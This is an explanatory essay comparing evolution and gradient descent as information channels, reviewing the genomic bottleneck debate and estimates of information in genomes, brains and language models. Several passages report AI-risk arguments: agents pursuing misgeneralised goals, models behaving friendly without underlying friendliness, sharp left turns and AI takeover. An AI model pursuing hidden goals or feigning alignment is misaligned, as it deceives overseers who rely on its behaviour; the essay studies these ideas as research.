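# Evolution and gradient descent: how much information each passes to the learner it produces

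## What do evolution and gradient descent do, and why are they compared?

Natural selection changes a population's genes when carriers of some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent trains neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems. It computes how changing each of a network's adjustable numbers would affect the network's error, then moves all of those numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Selection shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, while gradient descent can train a large language model, a network that predicts and writes text, within months. Neither process involves foresight, and both have produced things far more complex than the rules they follow. For that reason, people who study the risks of advanced AI have long used human evolution as a precedent for AI training, usually a discouraging one.

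The two processes also differ in how directly they shape the learner, which may make evolution a poor precedent for gradient descent. Natural selection shapes a human brain only through DNA, which can hold about 750 megabytes, and adults acquired most of their knowledge after birth. Gradient descent directly sets every adjustable number in the network.

### Natural selection

In Darwin's example, wolves differ in leg length. Those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and so leave more pups. The pups take after their parents, so the next generation has longer legs on average, and the process repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry follows this example with the conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates,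 and offspring resemble their parents in those rates. Philosophers have since found exceptions. For instance, a variant that leaves no more offspring than its rival but breeds twice as fast will also spread.

Suppose one gene comes in two versions (alleles), A and a, and A lengthens a wolf's legs a little. Each wolf carries two copies of the gene. If A makes up 10 per cent of all copies in a population of 1,000 wolves that mate at random, about 10 wolves have two As, 180 have one and 810 have none. Suppose also that wolves with two As leave 20 per cent more offspring than wolves with none, and wolves with one A leave 10 per cent more. Weighted by offspring, the three groups count for 12, 198 and 810, which makes 1,020. Wolves with one A pass it on half the time, so A's share of the next generation is (12 + 99) ÷ 1,020, or 10.9 per cent. If the advantage stays the same, A's share passes 90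 per cent in just under fifty generations. A spreads because its carriers get more food and leave more offspring, without anything having to predict that longer legs would help.

Luck also makes some animals leave more young than others. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that differences in reproduction count as selection only where differences in design caused them, and that fitness is not the number of offspring an individual happens to have. For example, two wolves of the same build are equally fit even if a falling tree kills one of them young.

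An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in spreading copies of its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. For example, a wolf and its sister may well have inherited the same rare gene from a parent. A gene that leads a wolf to feed its sister's pups can therefore spread even if the wolf has no pups of its own, if the help is large enough. When writers on AI discuss what evolution "optimised" humans for, they mean inclusive genetic fitness.

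### The genome

Selection changes the genome, which is all the DNA in a cell, from one generation to the next. DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genome* page puts the human total at about 3 billion bases. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, which reports the first reading without gaps, gives 3,054,815,472 for the DNA in the nucleus.

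Information is measured in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one base among four takes two such questions, first "is it A or C?" and then "is it the first of the remaining pair?", so each base can carry two bits (log₂ 4 = 2). The three billion bases of the human genome can therefore carry 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes at eight bits to the byte. The second strand of the double helix adds no information, because A always faces T and C always faces G. This figure is the most that the DNA could hold, and it is a poor guide to what an organism does with it. A rare Japanese flower, *Paris japonica*, has about 150 billion bases, fifty times the human number, according to NHGRI.

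NHGRI also states that a genome contains all the information an individual needs to develop and function. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) give reasons to doubt the word "all". They point out that a genome is too small to specify the number, position and type of every cell in the body, so it cannot be a blueprint. Its parts also don't match parts of the body one to one, as a blueprint's parts match those of a building. Comparing it to a computer program is little better, because that suggests an explicit list of instructions carried out in order, and biologists find no such list. Mitchell and Cheney consider "recipe" more accurate. A recipe sets up the conditions for baking without describing the chemistry that produces the cake, and the result varies each time.

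DNA specifies the make-up of proteins and contains stretches where proteins and other molecules bind more or less tightly. This binding helps determine which genes are active in which cells. The body, including the brain, then develops as many cells interact. Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and rebuilds a similar picture from them. In this comparison, embryonic development corresponds to the rebuilding.

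### Gradient descent

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters, and training consists in setting them. The smallest useful example has two weights:

output = w₁ × (first input) + w₂ × (second input)

Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1. In one training example, the inputs are 2 and 1 and the right answer is 3. The network's output is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, which is too low by 1. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, which here is 1² = 1.

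Next comes the question of which way to move each weight. The partial derivative of the error with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes when that weight moves and the other stays put. For a squared error it equals −2 × (right answer − output) × (the input that the weight multiplies):

for w₁: −2 × (3 − 2) × 2 = −4

for w₂: −2 × (3 − 2) × 1 = −2

The first line means that raising w₁ by 0.001 would lower the error by about 0.004. The two derivatives together are the gradient. Gradient descent subtracts from each weight its derivative multiplied by the learning rate, a number the engineer chooses. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and w₂ from 1 to 1.1. The output for the same inputs is now 2.5, and the error has dropped from 1 to 0.25. The first weight moved twice as far as the second because its input was twice as large, so changing it has twice the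 effect on the output.

Training a large model repeats this over an enormous amount of data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe the procedure in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For each batch of tokens (words or pieces of words), the computer works out how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each of the model's billions or trillions of weights had been slightly different. One of their examples, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights in 126 layers.

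Selection has no counterpart to the derivative. Mutations arise regardless of whether they would help, and selection acts on them through whether their carriers reproduce. However, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that selection can change how genes build an organism, whereas gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a fixed structure designed by engineers.

### The outer process and the inner learner

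Evolution and gradient descent both involve two levels, with a process at one level editing an algorithm at the other. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates this with an AI that plays Pac-Man. One algorithm takes in pixels and outputs moves, and another, probably some form of gradient descent, edits the first so that it plays better. In the case of the brain, the first algorithm takes in sights and sounds and outputs movements, and natural selection edits it through the genome. The editing process is the outer process, and the system it shapes is the inner learner. A brain is obviously a learner, and a language model is one to some extent, since it adapts to the text it is given even when its weights stay fixed.

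Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced names for the two levels that much of the later literature uses. The "base optimizer" is the outer process. A "mesa-optimizer" is a product of training that itself searches among possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective of its own, so not every inner learner is one. For example, a bottle cap's maker searched for a shape that would hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't search. A person planning a dinner does, guided by standards in their own head.

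An inner learner has designer information, which is fixed by whatever set the learner up, and information learned by experience. Before a child is born, selection has already determined that sugar will taste good and that signals from the eyes will reach the visual parts of the brain. The child learns its language, its friends' faces and the way to school through its senses. In an AI project, engineers set up the learner. In the toy network, they chose the formula, the squared error and the learning rate of 0.05, and the training case supplied the push that took w₁ from 0.5 to 0.7.

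That division makes gradient descent hard to place. It shapes the network as selection shapes the brain, but what it puts into the weights comes largely from data, as a child's knowledge does. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the LessWrong forum user CuriousApe11 (2023) therefore proposed matching it with the brain's learning rules. Writers still dispute this pairing.

### The standard comparison

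A familiar argument compares gradient descent to natural selection. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* describes the argument and then disputes it. According to the argument, evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, but humans did not end up pursuing it; they use contraception, for example. So if engineers optimise an AI for some goal, they should not expect the AI to pursue that goal.

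In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function (the rule that computes the error) does not instill that function as a goal the AI keeps pursuing when circumstances change. Natural selection applied a very simple criterion for a very long time, and humans still do not pursue fitness as such. He calls human evolution the only known case of an outer process producing general intelligence.

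An older essay of his, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, explains how such a gap can arise. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked them ate better and left more children, so the liking became common. Those people didn't need to want to spread their genes, and selection didn't favour such a desire as long as liking sugar and fat was enough. Once foods like ice cream became available, the same liking led people to eat things that harm them.

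Hubinger and colleagues describe a parallel case in AI. An agent is trained in mazes where it earns a point for each door it reaches, and every door is red. The goals "reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same score, so training on that score can't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

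*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* claims that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. Nobody in this debate needs to claim that people don't care about having descendants. The paper's more contested claim, and the source of the worry, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. *AGI Ruin* adds that farming did not lead humans away from genetic fitness but contraception and other late technology did, so a system could seem to have the intended goal for most of its development and then depart from it quickly.

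People disagree about how much the example shows. Hubinger and colleagues offered it as "an evocative analogy" and only to some extent as a proof that such a mismatch can exist. One reply starts from a difference in how the two processes produce a learner. Selection alters DNA, a short code that helps to grow a brain, and the brain then learns for itself. Gradient descent directly alters the numbers the network computes with. Whether this difference matters is an open question. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply in *AGI Ruin* ("gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck") and called it a rationalisation. Yet in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares treat the same difference as an important reason to expect AI systems to turn out less like humans.

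## What does the bottleneck claim say?

The bottleneck claim is that brains and AI systems differ in kind because only brains depend on information passed on in something as small as the genome. Proponents have used this claim to explain why people can master tasks none of their ancestors faced, and why they care about one another. The term is unrelated to geneticists' use of "bottleneck" for a sharp drop in a population's size.

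### Rederiving what parents knew

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated AI risk with Yudkowsky in chat channels that MIRI had set up. Ngo thought that engineers might build AIs that understand the world much better than people do but are less "agentic", meaning roughly less inclined to pursue goals. He argued, as one reason, that humans face a "genomic bottleneck" that neural networks don't, so each person has to learn afresh everything their parents knew about the world. He thought that with a looser bottleneck, individual humans would have been much worse at tasks that were new to them.

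Ngo didn't explain how the second statement follows from the first, but an example can show the connection. If ancient toolmakers' genes had given their children complete knowledge of the local stone, plants and animals, those children would have gained little from being good learners, so selection would have done little to improve their learning. Real children were born without that knowledge, and those who learned quickly from their surroundings did better. A brain that can learn the plants of any valley can also learn to drive a car. By the same reasoning, a network with room to store a separate solution to every kind of training problem has less need for a general method.

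Ngo concluded that the bottleneck had made humans more agentic. He also pointed to the ancestral environment, where people had to spend their days surviving instead of solving maths problems. An AI with neither of these in its past might help people work out how to make AI safe before anyone built an AI that would decide to take over the world.

Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's point about the bottleneck and called its effect on human agency indisputable, but he rejected Ngo's conclusion about how safely an AI could do science. He thought Ngo overestimated how far one ability can be separated from another. In his view, engineers would struggle to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, and people prove theorems partly with the same reasoning they use on stone tools and on each other.

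Ngo's claim is about hypothetical humans with a looser bottleneck. Since no such humans have existed, evidence for the claim has to come from other learners, and neither participant in the exchange offered any.

### Yudkowsky's argument from 7.5 megabytes

Yudkowsky gave a longer version in a later chat with the blogger Scott Alexander. They began with parents who punish their child for stealing. A few people learn from this only not to get caught, but most come to feel some real aversion to stealing. Alexander asked why an AI punished for stealing would not develop this aversion too.

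Yudkowsky replied that what children learn from moral teaching depends heavily on what is innate in them. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold contains no plan for a coat, and an animal needs more innate machinery to grow one in response to cold than to grow one regardless. Another species in the same cold may not grow one at all. In his account, punishment and kindness work on children because a child's brain comes with ready-made parts that experience can assemble into a morality.

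He cited the Wason selection task as evidence for such parts. In this puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do better when the rule is about cheating than when a puzzle of the same form is about letters and numbers, and the usual explanation is an inborn ability to detect cheats. Alexander proposed a simpler explanation for the reluctance to steal. Five-year-olds get caught even when they think they won't, so "never steal" works better for them than "don't steal if you'll get caught", and they never revise the rule. Yudkowsky answered that experimental psychology as a whole counts against treating children as blank slates. That may be right, but the card puzzle tests how well people detect cheating and doesn't show where the reluctance to steal comes from.

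Alexander then asked why it should matter whether selection or gradient descent does the building. "It's about the size of the information bottleneck," Yudkowsky answered. His argument, drawn together from several of his replies, has seven steps:

1. The inherited message is small. Suppose that 90 per cent of the genome's 750 megabytes is junk, and that a tenth of the rest is code for wiring the brain. That leaves 7.5 megabytes to wire a brain with 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.
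2. An adult contains far more information than that. The spinal cord alone, with about 70 million neurons, probably does. The rest builds up as the wiring code runs, while the baby learns to move its muscles, its eyes open and it later learns to read.
3. Anything innate has to fit into the 7.5 megabytes, including whatever makes cheating easier to reason about than letters and numbers.
4. Selection fills this space slowly. Mutations arise one at a time, and even a fairly good one needs hundreds or thousands of generations to spread through the population and become a reliable base for others.
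5. New functions therefore grow out of old parts. Every part of an organism began as a copying error that happened to work better than the original.
6. Selection accordingly tends to solve a social problem with a cheap addition to machinery that already exists. Empathy is his example.
7. Gradient descent adjusts a far larger set of numbers directly, so it has no reason to find the same cheap additions. No choice of loss function will make it produce something like an evolved human.

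In the empathy example, an animal that lives among others of its kind benefits when they owe it favours, and to do a favour it must know what the other would like. If it already predicts its companions by running its own brain in a mode where it pretends to be one of them, it can find out what a companion would like by noticing what it feels in that mode. One more small change makes the animal actually feel some of what it imagines the other feeling, as when people wince at seeing someone drop a rock on their own foot.

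The relative ease of evolving simple preferences also adds to Yudkowsky's older account of why people like sugar and fat without wanting to spread their genes. A mutation can far more easily make an animal dislike rotten food than make it want to maximise its genetic fitness and know from birth how eating rotten food leads to fewer offspring.

The percentages in the first step are assumptions ("let's say"), and the true amount of wiring code could differ a good deal from 7.5 megabytes. But even if all 750 megabytes of the genome were wiring code, it could not list the brain's connections one by one, because it would have only one bit for about every 17,000 synapses. At 7.5 megabytes, it has one bit for every 1.7 million.

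The later steps are less secure. Yudkowsky told Alexander that nobody can yet explain how genetic wiring code builds empathy, so the claim that empathy needs only "extremely simple circuits" is a conjecture. The argument also combines two limits, the size of the genome and the way selection changes it, though either could exist without the other. A genome ten times as large would still change by mutations, and selection would still build new functions out of old ones. If empathy is a small addition to older machinery, this step-by-step construction may explain that more than a shortage of space does.

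Besides the bottleneck, Yudkowsky argued that human moral feelings also reflect a particular history, in which people dealt with each other repeatedly, knew each other's reputations imperfectly, and deceived and caught deceivers without either side fully winning. He thought that producing humans again would require rerunning something a lot like Earth. An engineer who limited the code specifying a network to 7.5 megabytes would still be missing that history. Alexander then asked whether copying the brain's structure and its training data would be enough, which depends on what in AI training corresponds to the genome.

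### The 2025 restatement

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares start with the most obvious difference, the data. AIs learn from human text and artificial tasks, whereas human ancestors lived in hunter-gatherer bands where they had to cooperate, compete and find mates. Some people therefore propose training AIs in simulated tribes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to fail, because even evolution would almost certainly not produce the same results if rerun from the jellyfish stage. Biologists also have only partial theories of how human friendship arose, so a designer of simulated tribes would probably leave out something vital.

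Yudkowsky and Soares then use the bottleneck to explain human friendship and honesty. Human ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. An animal could do this by knowing in detail when to act friendly and when betrayal is safe, or by actually being a good friend, which takes less information to encode in genes. Similarly, a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store huge numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly behaviour case by case, without any underlying friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares say they "suspect" this, and they grant that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions.

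*Human Values Are Contingent*, a companion page in the same supplement, retells the empathy story and adds a different kind of reason. People can use their own brains as a template for other people's because the brains are alike. An AI that learns to predict humans has no toes and no pain signals, so it can't work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. This reason doesn't depend on the size of a message, since even a network grown from a very short code would lack toes and pain signals.

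Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that timing mattered. Human affections evolved before people could work out by explicit reasoning whom it was advantageous to help, so friendship, romantic love and family love merged into a general goodwill. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead have evolved to care about others in proportion to shared descent, with one individual counting for 50 per cent and another for 12.5. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their account of empathy as an oversimplified guess.

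Lions, one of their own examples, routinely kill the cubs of other lions, though they too inherit everything innate through a genome. A narrow bottleneck therefore doesn't produce kindness by itself. At most, it lets a genome specify a certain kind of kindness with little information, in animals that need allies and can already imagine each other's thoughts.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that selection among human ancestors could add only a handful of bits to the genome per generation. By its account, a model gains more information from a thousand batches of text through gradient descent than genes gain from a thousand generations of selection. Fruit of Preterition's *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post written under Ngo's mentorship, collects classical mathematical limits on selection and ties the limit per generation to the effective population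 size.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the wide channel to explain a weakness of AI. Their "wild guess" is that a language model of 2024 was largely an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, because training had room to store very many of them and the model could take only about 500 computing steps in sequence for each token. This resembles Ngo's view that a tight bottleneck made humans better at novel tasks. But by August 2025 they found the newest models less shallow than those of the year before. Gradient descent still set every weight in the newer models, so a wide channel does not by itself keep a network shallow.

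### Three theses

The bottleneck claim combines three theses, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- The genome's message is small compared with what an adult brain contains.
- The smallness of the message shapes what selection builds.
- AI training, which has no such limit, therefore gives AIs different values from those of humans.

A rough count is enough to tell whether the message is small. A person can accept that the message is small and still doubt that its size had any particular effect on the brain. Showing an effect would require comparing learners grown from short codes with learners grown from long ones. Ngo and Yudkowsky also have different effects in mind, and either could be real without the other. Ngo thinks the bottleneck produced general learning ability, while Yudkowsky's argument to Alexander is about simple social feelings.

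The thesis about values needs still more support. Suppose selection did give humans real friendship because real friendship took little information to encode. Gradient descent would then lack one reason to produce friendship, but it might still produce it for another. The most obvious candidate is the training data, which people wrote and which is full of friendship. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI doesn't need to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say, and doesn't need to become friendly to predict friendly people. Their example shows that a network can predict a trait without having it. But to learn how often training on human text produces something like the trait anyway, we have to study actual networks, because we can't infer it from the size of the genome.

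The thesis could also be true for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck. If AIs end up with strange values because they learn from text and artificial tasks instead of life in a hunter-gatherer band, then they would differ from humans in the same way whatever the size of the human genome.

### One difference, two conclusions

Yudkowsky uses the difference between the two processes to argue that AIs will not acquire a human-like morality, while the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses it to argue that evolution is not evidence of danger. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) answers Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point generalise suddenly while its good behaviour does not. Pope starts from the fact that whatever an animal learns in its lifetime dies with it unless culture passes it on. In another posting of the essay, *Does human evolution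 imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, he argues that AI developers don't train their systems this way, so the gap between what humans want and genetic fitness is no evidence about AI.

Someone could accept both conclusions, that human kindness is no reason to expect kind AIs and that human indifference to genetic fitness is no reason to expect treacherous ones. Evolution would then be a poor guide to either outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares don't take that position. According to the forum post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, their book's main argument that alignment methods based on gradient descent will fail is that gradient descent resembles natural selection.

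The book and its supplement can both be right if the analogy between evolution and gradient descent only needs to show that a process can optimise hard for one thing and produce a learner with a different goal, while the differences between the two processes affect what that goal is. But Yudkowsky's own explanation of the human case makes even this limited conclusion harder to apply to gradient descent. If humans evolved a dislike of rotten food because a desire for fitness was too difficult to encode, then a process that can encode the more difficult goal might leave a smaller gap between what it optimises for and the goal the learner ends up with.

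Yudkowsky granted something close to this in a discussion with Alexander about an imaginary AI for the video game Minecraft. Its networks would be much larger than the innate code in a human brain. If the AI valued anything other than the achievements that earned reward, and this showed up in play, further training could remove it. He added that this holds only if the AI later faces the same situations as in training. He worries about AIs powerful enough to matter, which he expects to face situations that nobody could safely include in their training.

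## How much information is in a genome, a brain and a trained network?

A count of bits can measure capacity, the most that a store could hold, or content, the useful information it does hold. A new hard disk may have a capacity of a terabyte and almost no content. Even a full disk can have very little content. A million alternating ones and zeros take up a million bits, but a program of a few dozen characters can print them all. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest description that reproduces it. No general method can compute this length, but the length of any description that works is an upper limit.

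Researchers have estimated both the capacity and the content of genomes, brains and networks. Comparing the capacity of one with the content of another can make the genome look tens of millions of times smaller than the brain, or several times larger.

### How much of the genome carries a message

The human genome has 3 billion bases, which can store 750 megabytes at two bits each. Each person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are almost identical, so the second adds little information. The amount of useful information is harder to measure, because much of the DNA may do nothing for the organism.

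The best-known dispute about this began in 2012, when the ENCODE project (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements) assigned a "biochemical function" to 80 per cent of the genome. Its researchers tested many types of human cell and counted a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one test found activity there in at least one cell type, such as the copying of that stretch into RNA. As *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts, critics soon objected that this definition was extremely loose. It includes introns, for instance, which cells copy into RNA and then cut out before making a protein. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, questioned whether being copied is enough to make an intron functional, and pointed out that ENCODE's 80 per cent figure depends on which experiments the researchers chose and where they set their statistical cutoffs.

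Rands and colleagues instead used selection to measure function. Mutations insert and delete bases throughout the genome. These changes can persist where they do no harm, so gaps appear there at random intervals when two species' genomes are compared. Selection tends to remove changes that would harm the animal, which leaves long stretches without gaps. Rands and colleagues calculated how many long gap-free stretches would arise by chance and attributed the excess to selection.

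By this measure, selection has preserved about 69 million bases in both humans and mice, and about 111 million in both humans and horses. The number is generally higher for more closely related species, because each lineage gains and loses functional DNA over time. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to the present-day human genome and estimated 253 million bases, or 8.2 per cent of the total, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. At two bits each, these bases can carry 506 million bits, or 63 megabytes. ENCODE's 80 per cent could carry 600 megabytes.

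Later estimates also vary. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* combined 22 kinds of evidence, including biochemical activity and similarity between species, and classed 33.3 per cent of the genome as functional, or 250 megabytes. Christmas and colleagues compared 240 mammal species and found that selection has preserved at least 11.6 per cent of the human genome, or 332 million bases, which could carry 83 megabytes (described in Ponting, 2023, *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*).

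The bottleneck claim is about what selection can pass on, so it needs an estimate based on selection. If changes to a stretch of DNA make no difference to survival or reproduction, mutations will build up there until any information it held is lost. ENCODE's 80 per cent instead measures how much DNA takes part in the cell's chemistry. Yudkowsky assumed 10 per cent, which lies between the estimates by Rands and colleagues and by Christmas and colleagues.

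The true content could be well below 63 megabytes. Rands and colleagues looked for stretches where inserting or deleting bases does harm, but swapping one base for another there may be harmless. If two of the four bases work equally well at a position, that position carries one bit instead of two. Christmas and colleagues could identify 101 million preserved bases individually, which can hold up to 25 megabytes. The figure of 253 million bases is also uncertain because it is an extrapolation that assumes the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time.

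If a tenth of the functional DNA wires the brain, as Yudkowsky guesses, the 63 megabytes shrink to 6.3, close to his own figure of 7.5. But the share may have no definite value, because the same genes help to build many parts of the body, such as kidneys and brains. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, from June 2026, reports that humans have around 20,000 genes and that muscle, brain and skin cells differ in which of them they switch on. If we count every functional base that a brain needs, including those that keep its cells alive, the brain's share could approach the full 63 megabytes.

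### Whether a genome's information can be counted in bases

The same article gives grounds for doubting that a genome's information can be measured in bits. Like Mitchell and Cheney, it rejects the comparison with a blueprint or a program, because cells use the genome differently in different circumstances. A protein that switches a gene on in one type of cell may switch it off in another, depending on which other proteins are present. Tightly packed DNA is hard for these proteins to reach, so its genes are usually inactive. A cell can also make different proteins from one gene by cutting and joining its RNA copy in different ways. It seems odd to say that a base contains two bits if it has no fixed meaning.

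However, capacity doesn't depend on meaning. Suppose we could change one base in a fertilised egg and keep everything else the same, including the egg's surroundings and every chance event. The base has four possible values, so changing it could produce at most four different embryos, however complicated the chemistry in between. Changing two bases could produce at most sixteen. By the same reasoning, 3 billion bases can carry at most 6 billion bits, at two bits per base. One stretch of DNA may influence several genes, which makes it more useful but doesn't increase the number of sequences it could have.

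The 750 megabytes limit only what the DNA sequence can carry. A child also inherits a working egg cell. Chemical marks attached to DNA affect how cells use it, and dividing cells copy these marks along with the DNA. Diet, microbes and culture matter too. The biologist Adrian Woolfson, quoted in Quanta Magazine, considers such layers as important as the genome. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, therefore call the genome's size only an "approximate upper bound" on what one generation transmits to the next. These routes matter to the bottleneck claim to the extent that changes can accumulate in them over many generations, as they clearly can in culture.

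### The brain's wiring and an adult's knowledge

Writing out a brain's wiring in full would take a very long list. If we group the connections by the neuron that sends the signal, each entry only has to name the neuron that receives it. A human brain has nearly 90 billion neurons, and picking one of them takes about 36 yes-or-no questions (2³⁶ is about 69 billion). The size of the list is then:

100 trillion synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 quadrillion bits = 450 terabytes

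Recording the strength of each connection would add more. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which they put at about 10 billion neurons. They estimate that recording its wiring would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can hold.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which they use as a comparison, does not have this problem. It has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs 302 × 302 entries of one bit each, or about 91,000 bits. Its genome has about 100 million bases and can carry 200 million bits, enough for more than 2,000 copies of the table. The human genome has only about thirty times as many bases but far more wiring to specify.

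Describing a brain's wiring would take 450 terabytes only if the wiring followed no pattern, and real brains contain a great deal of pattern. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example of "connect to your four nearest neighbors", a rule that describes a grid of any size in a few words, while a list of the grid's connections would grow with every neuron added. A full list of a brain's connections also includes accidents of growth, which take up bits but have no use. For both reasons, 450 terabytes is a poor estimate of how much a brain knows.

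In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information the brain holds from what people can remember. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes some of his methods. One used tests of whether people recognised pictures they had seen before. Landauer supposed that the brain stores each picture as a random string of bits, and calculated how long the strings would have to be to explain people's accuracy. If they were too short, new pictures would match old ones by chance so often that people would make more mistakes than they do. He arrived at 10 to 14 bits per picture. He also estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. All his estimates of the total came to around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

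That total may leave out a lot. Recognising a picture doesn't use everything a brain has learned about keeping a bicycle upright or judging distances. Another researcher criticised the method in 1988, and Landauer titled his reply *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*. Estimates of capacity are much higher. Mollica and Piantadosi mention an older upper limit of 10¹³ bits (1.25 terabytes), based on the number of synapses in the cortex, which is ten thousand times Landauer's figure. Another old limit, based on the number of nerve impulses in a lifetime, is 10²⁰ bits.

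Mollica and Piantadosi made their own estimate for one kind of knowledge, a native speaker's English. They measured learning as a reduction in uncertainty and took the parts of the language one at a time:

- **Speech sounds.** They allowed 50 distinct sounds at 15 bits each, or 750 bits.
- **The sounds of words.** They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms, and 10 bits to remember how each one sounds, or 400,000 bits.
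- **The meanings of words.** They treated a meaning as a region in a space with 300 dimensions. Learning a word narrows down its position by about one bit in each dimension, so 40,000 words take 12 million bits.
- **How common words are.** They asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and the answers were right 76.6 per cent of the time. People would do about this well if they sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word, or 80,000 bits in all.
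- **Grammar.** The words of a three-word sentence can group in two ways, so knowing the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, which makes 14 bits. Over 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover English grammar, the bits add up to 697.

The total for a language is about 12.5 million bits (roughly 1.5 megabytes), with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits. A child who learned this over 18 years would take in nearly 2,000 bits a day. Word meanings make up 96 per cent of the total and are the hardest part to estimate, because researchers have no agreed theory of what a meaning is. The estimate leaves out tone of voice and the knowledge of which words tend to follow each other, among other things. Even if it is several times too low, a language would still take up much less space than the 63 megabytes of preserved DNA, so a shortage of space cannot be the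 only reason babies aren't born knowing a language.

### What a network can store

The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information training can store in a language model's weights.

Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a set of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048) and a whole sequence carried 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability of one half instead of 1 in 2,048, someone with the model needs only one more bit to identify the token, so the model has supplied the other ten. The researchers added up the bits a model supplied across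 all its training sequences. This total rose as they gave a model more sequences, then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity.

Models with 100,000 to 20 million weights could memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits did not increase capacity. These figures are lower limits, since gradient descent may miss weight settings that would store more.

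Other experiments have given lower figures. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight when they learn made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), models that had to memorise random labels stored about 0.8 bits per weight. The result evidently depends on the kind of model and what it has to memorise. Llama 3.1 405B would store 182 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per weight, 101 at 2 bits and 41 at 0.8 bits. All three figures assume that a result from much smaller models holds for one with 405 billion weights.

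Capacity and content differ in networks as well. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised particular passages until they reached their capacity. With still more text, they memorised less of each passage and began to learn general patterns. Large models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Gradient descent therefore does have a bottleneck, although 3.6 gigabytes is still nearly 500 times Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes.

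Engineers also write a program that sets up the network and runs the training. At 40 characters a line, the program takes up 40 kilobytes if it has 1,000 lines and 4 megabytes if it has 100,000. These figures leave out the software libraries and operating system that the program relies on. Similarly, the figure of 750 megabytes for the genome leaves out the living cell that the genome relies on.

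### What a different number would change

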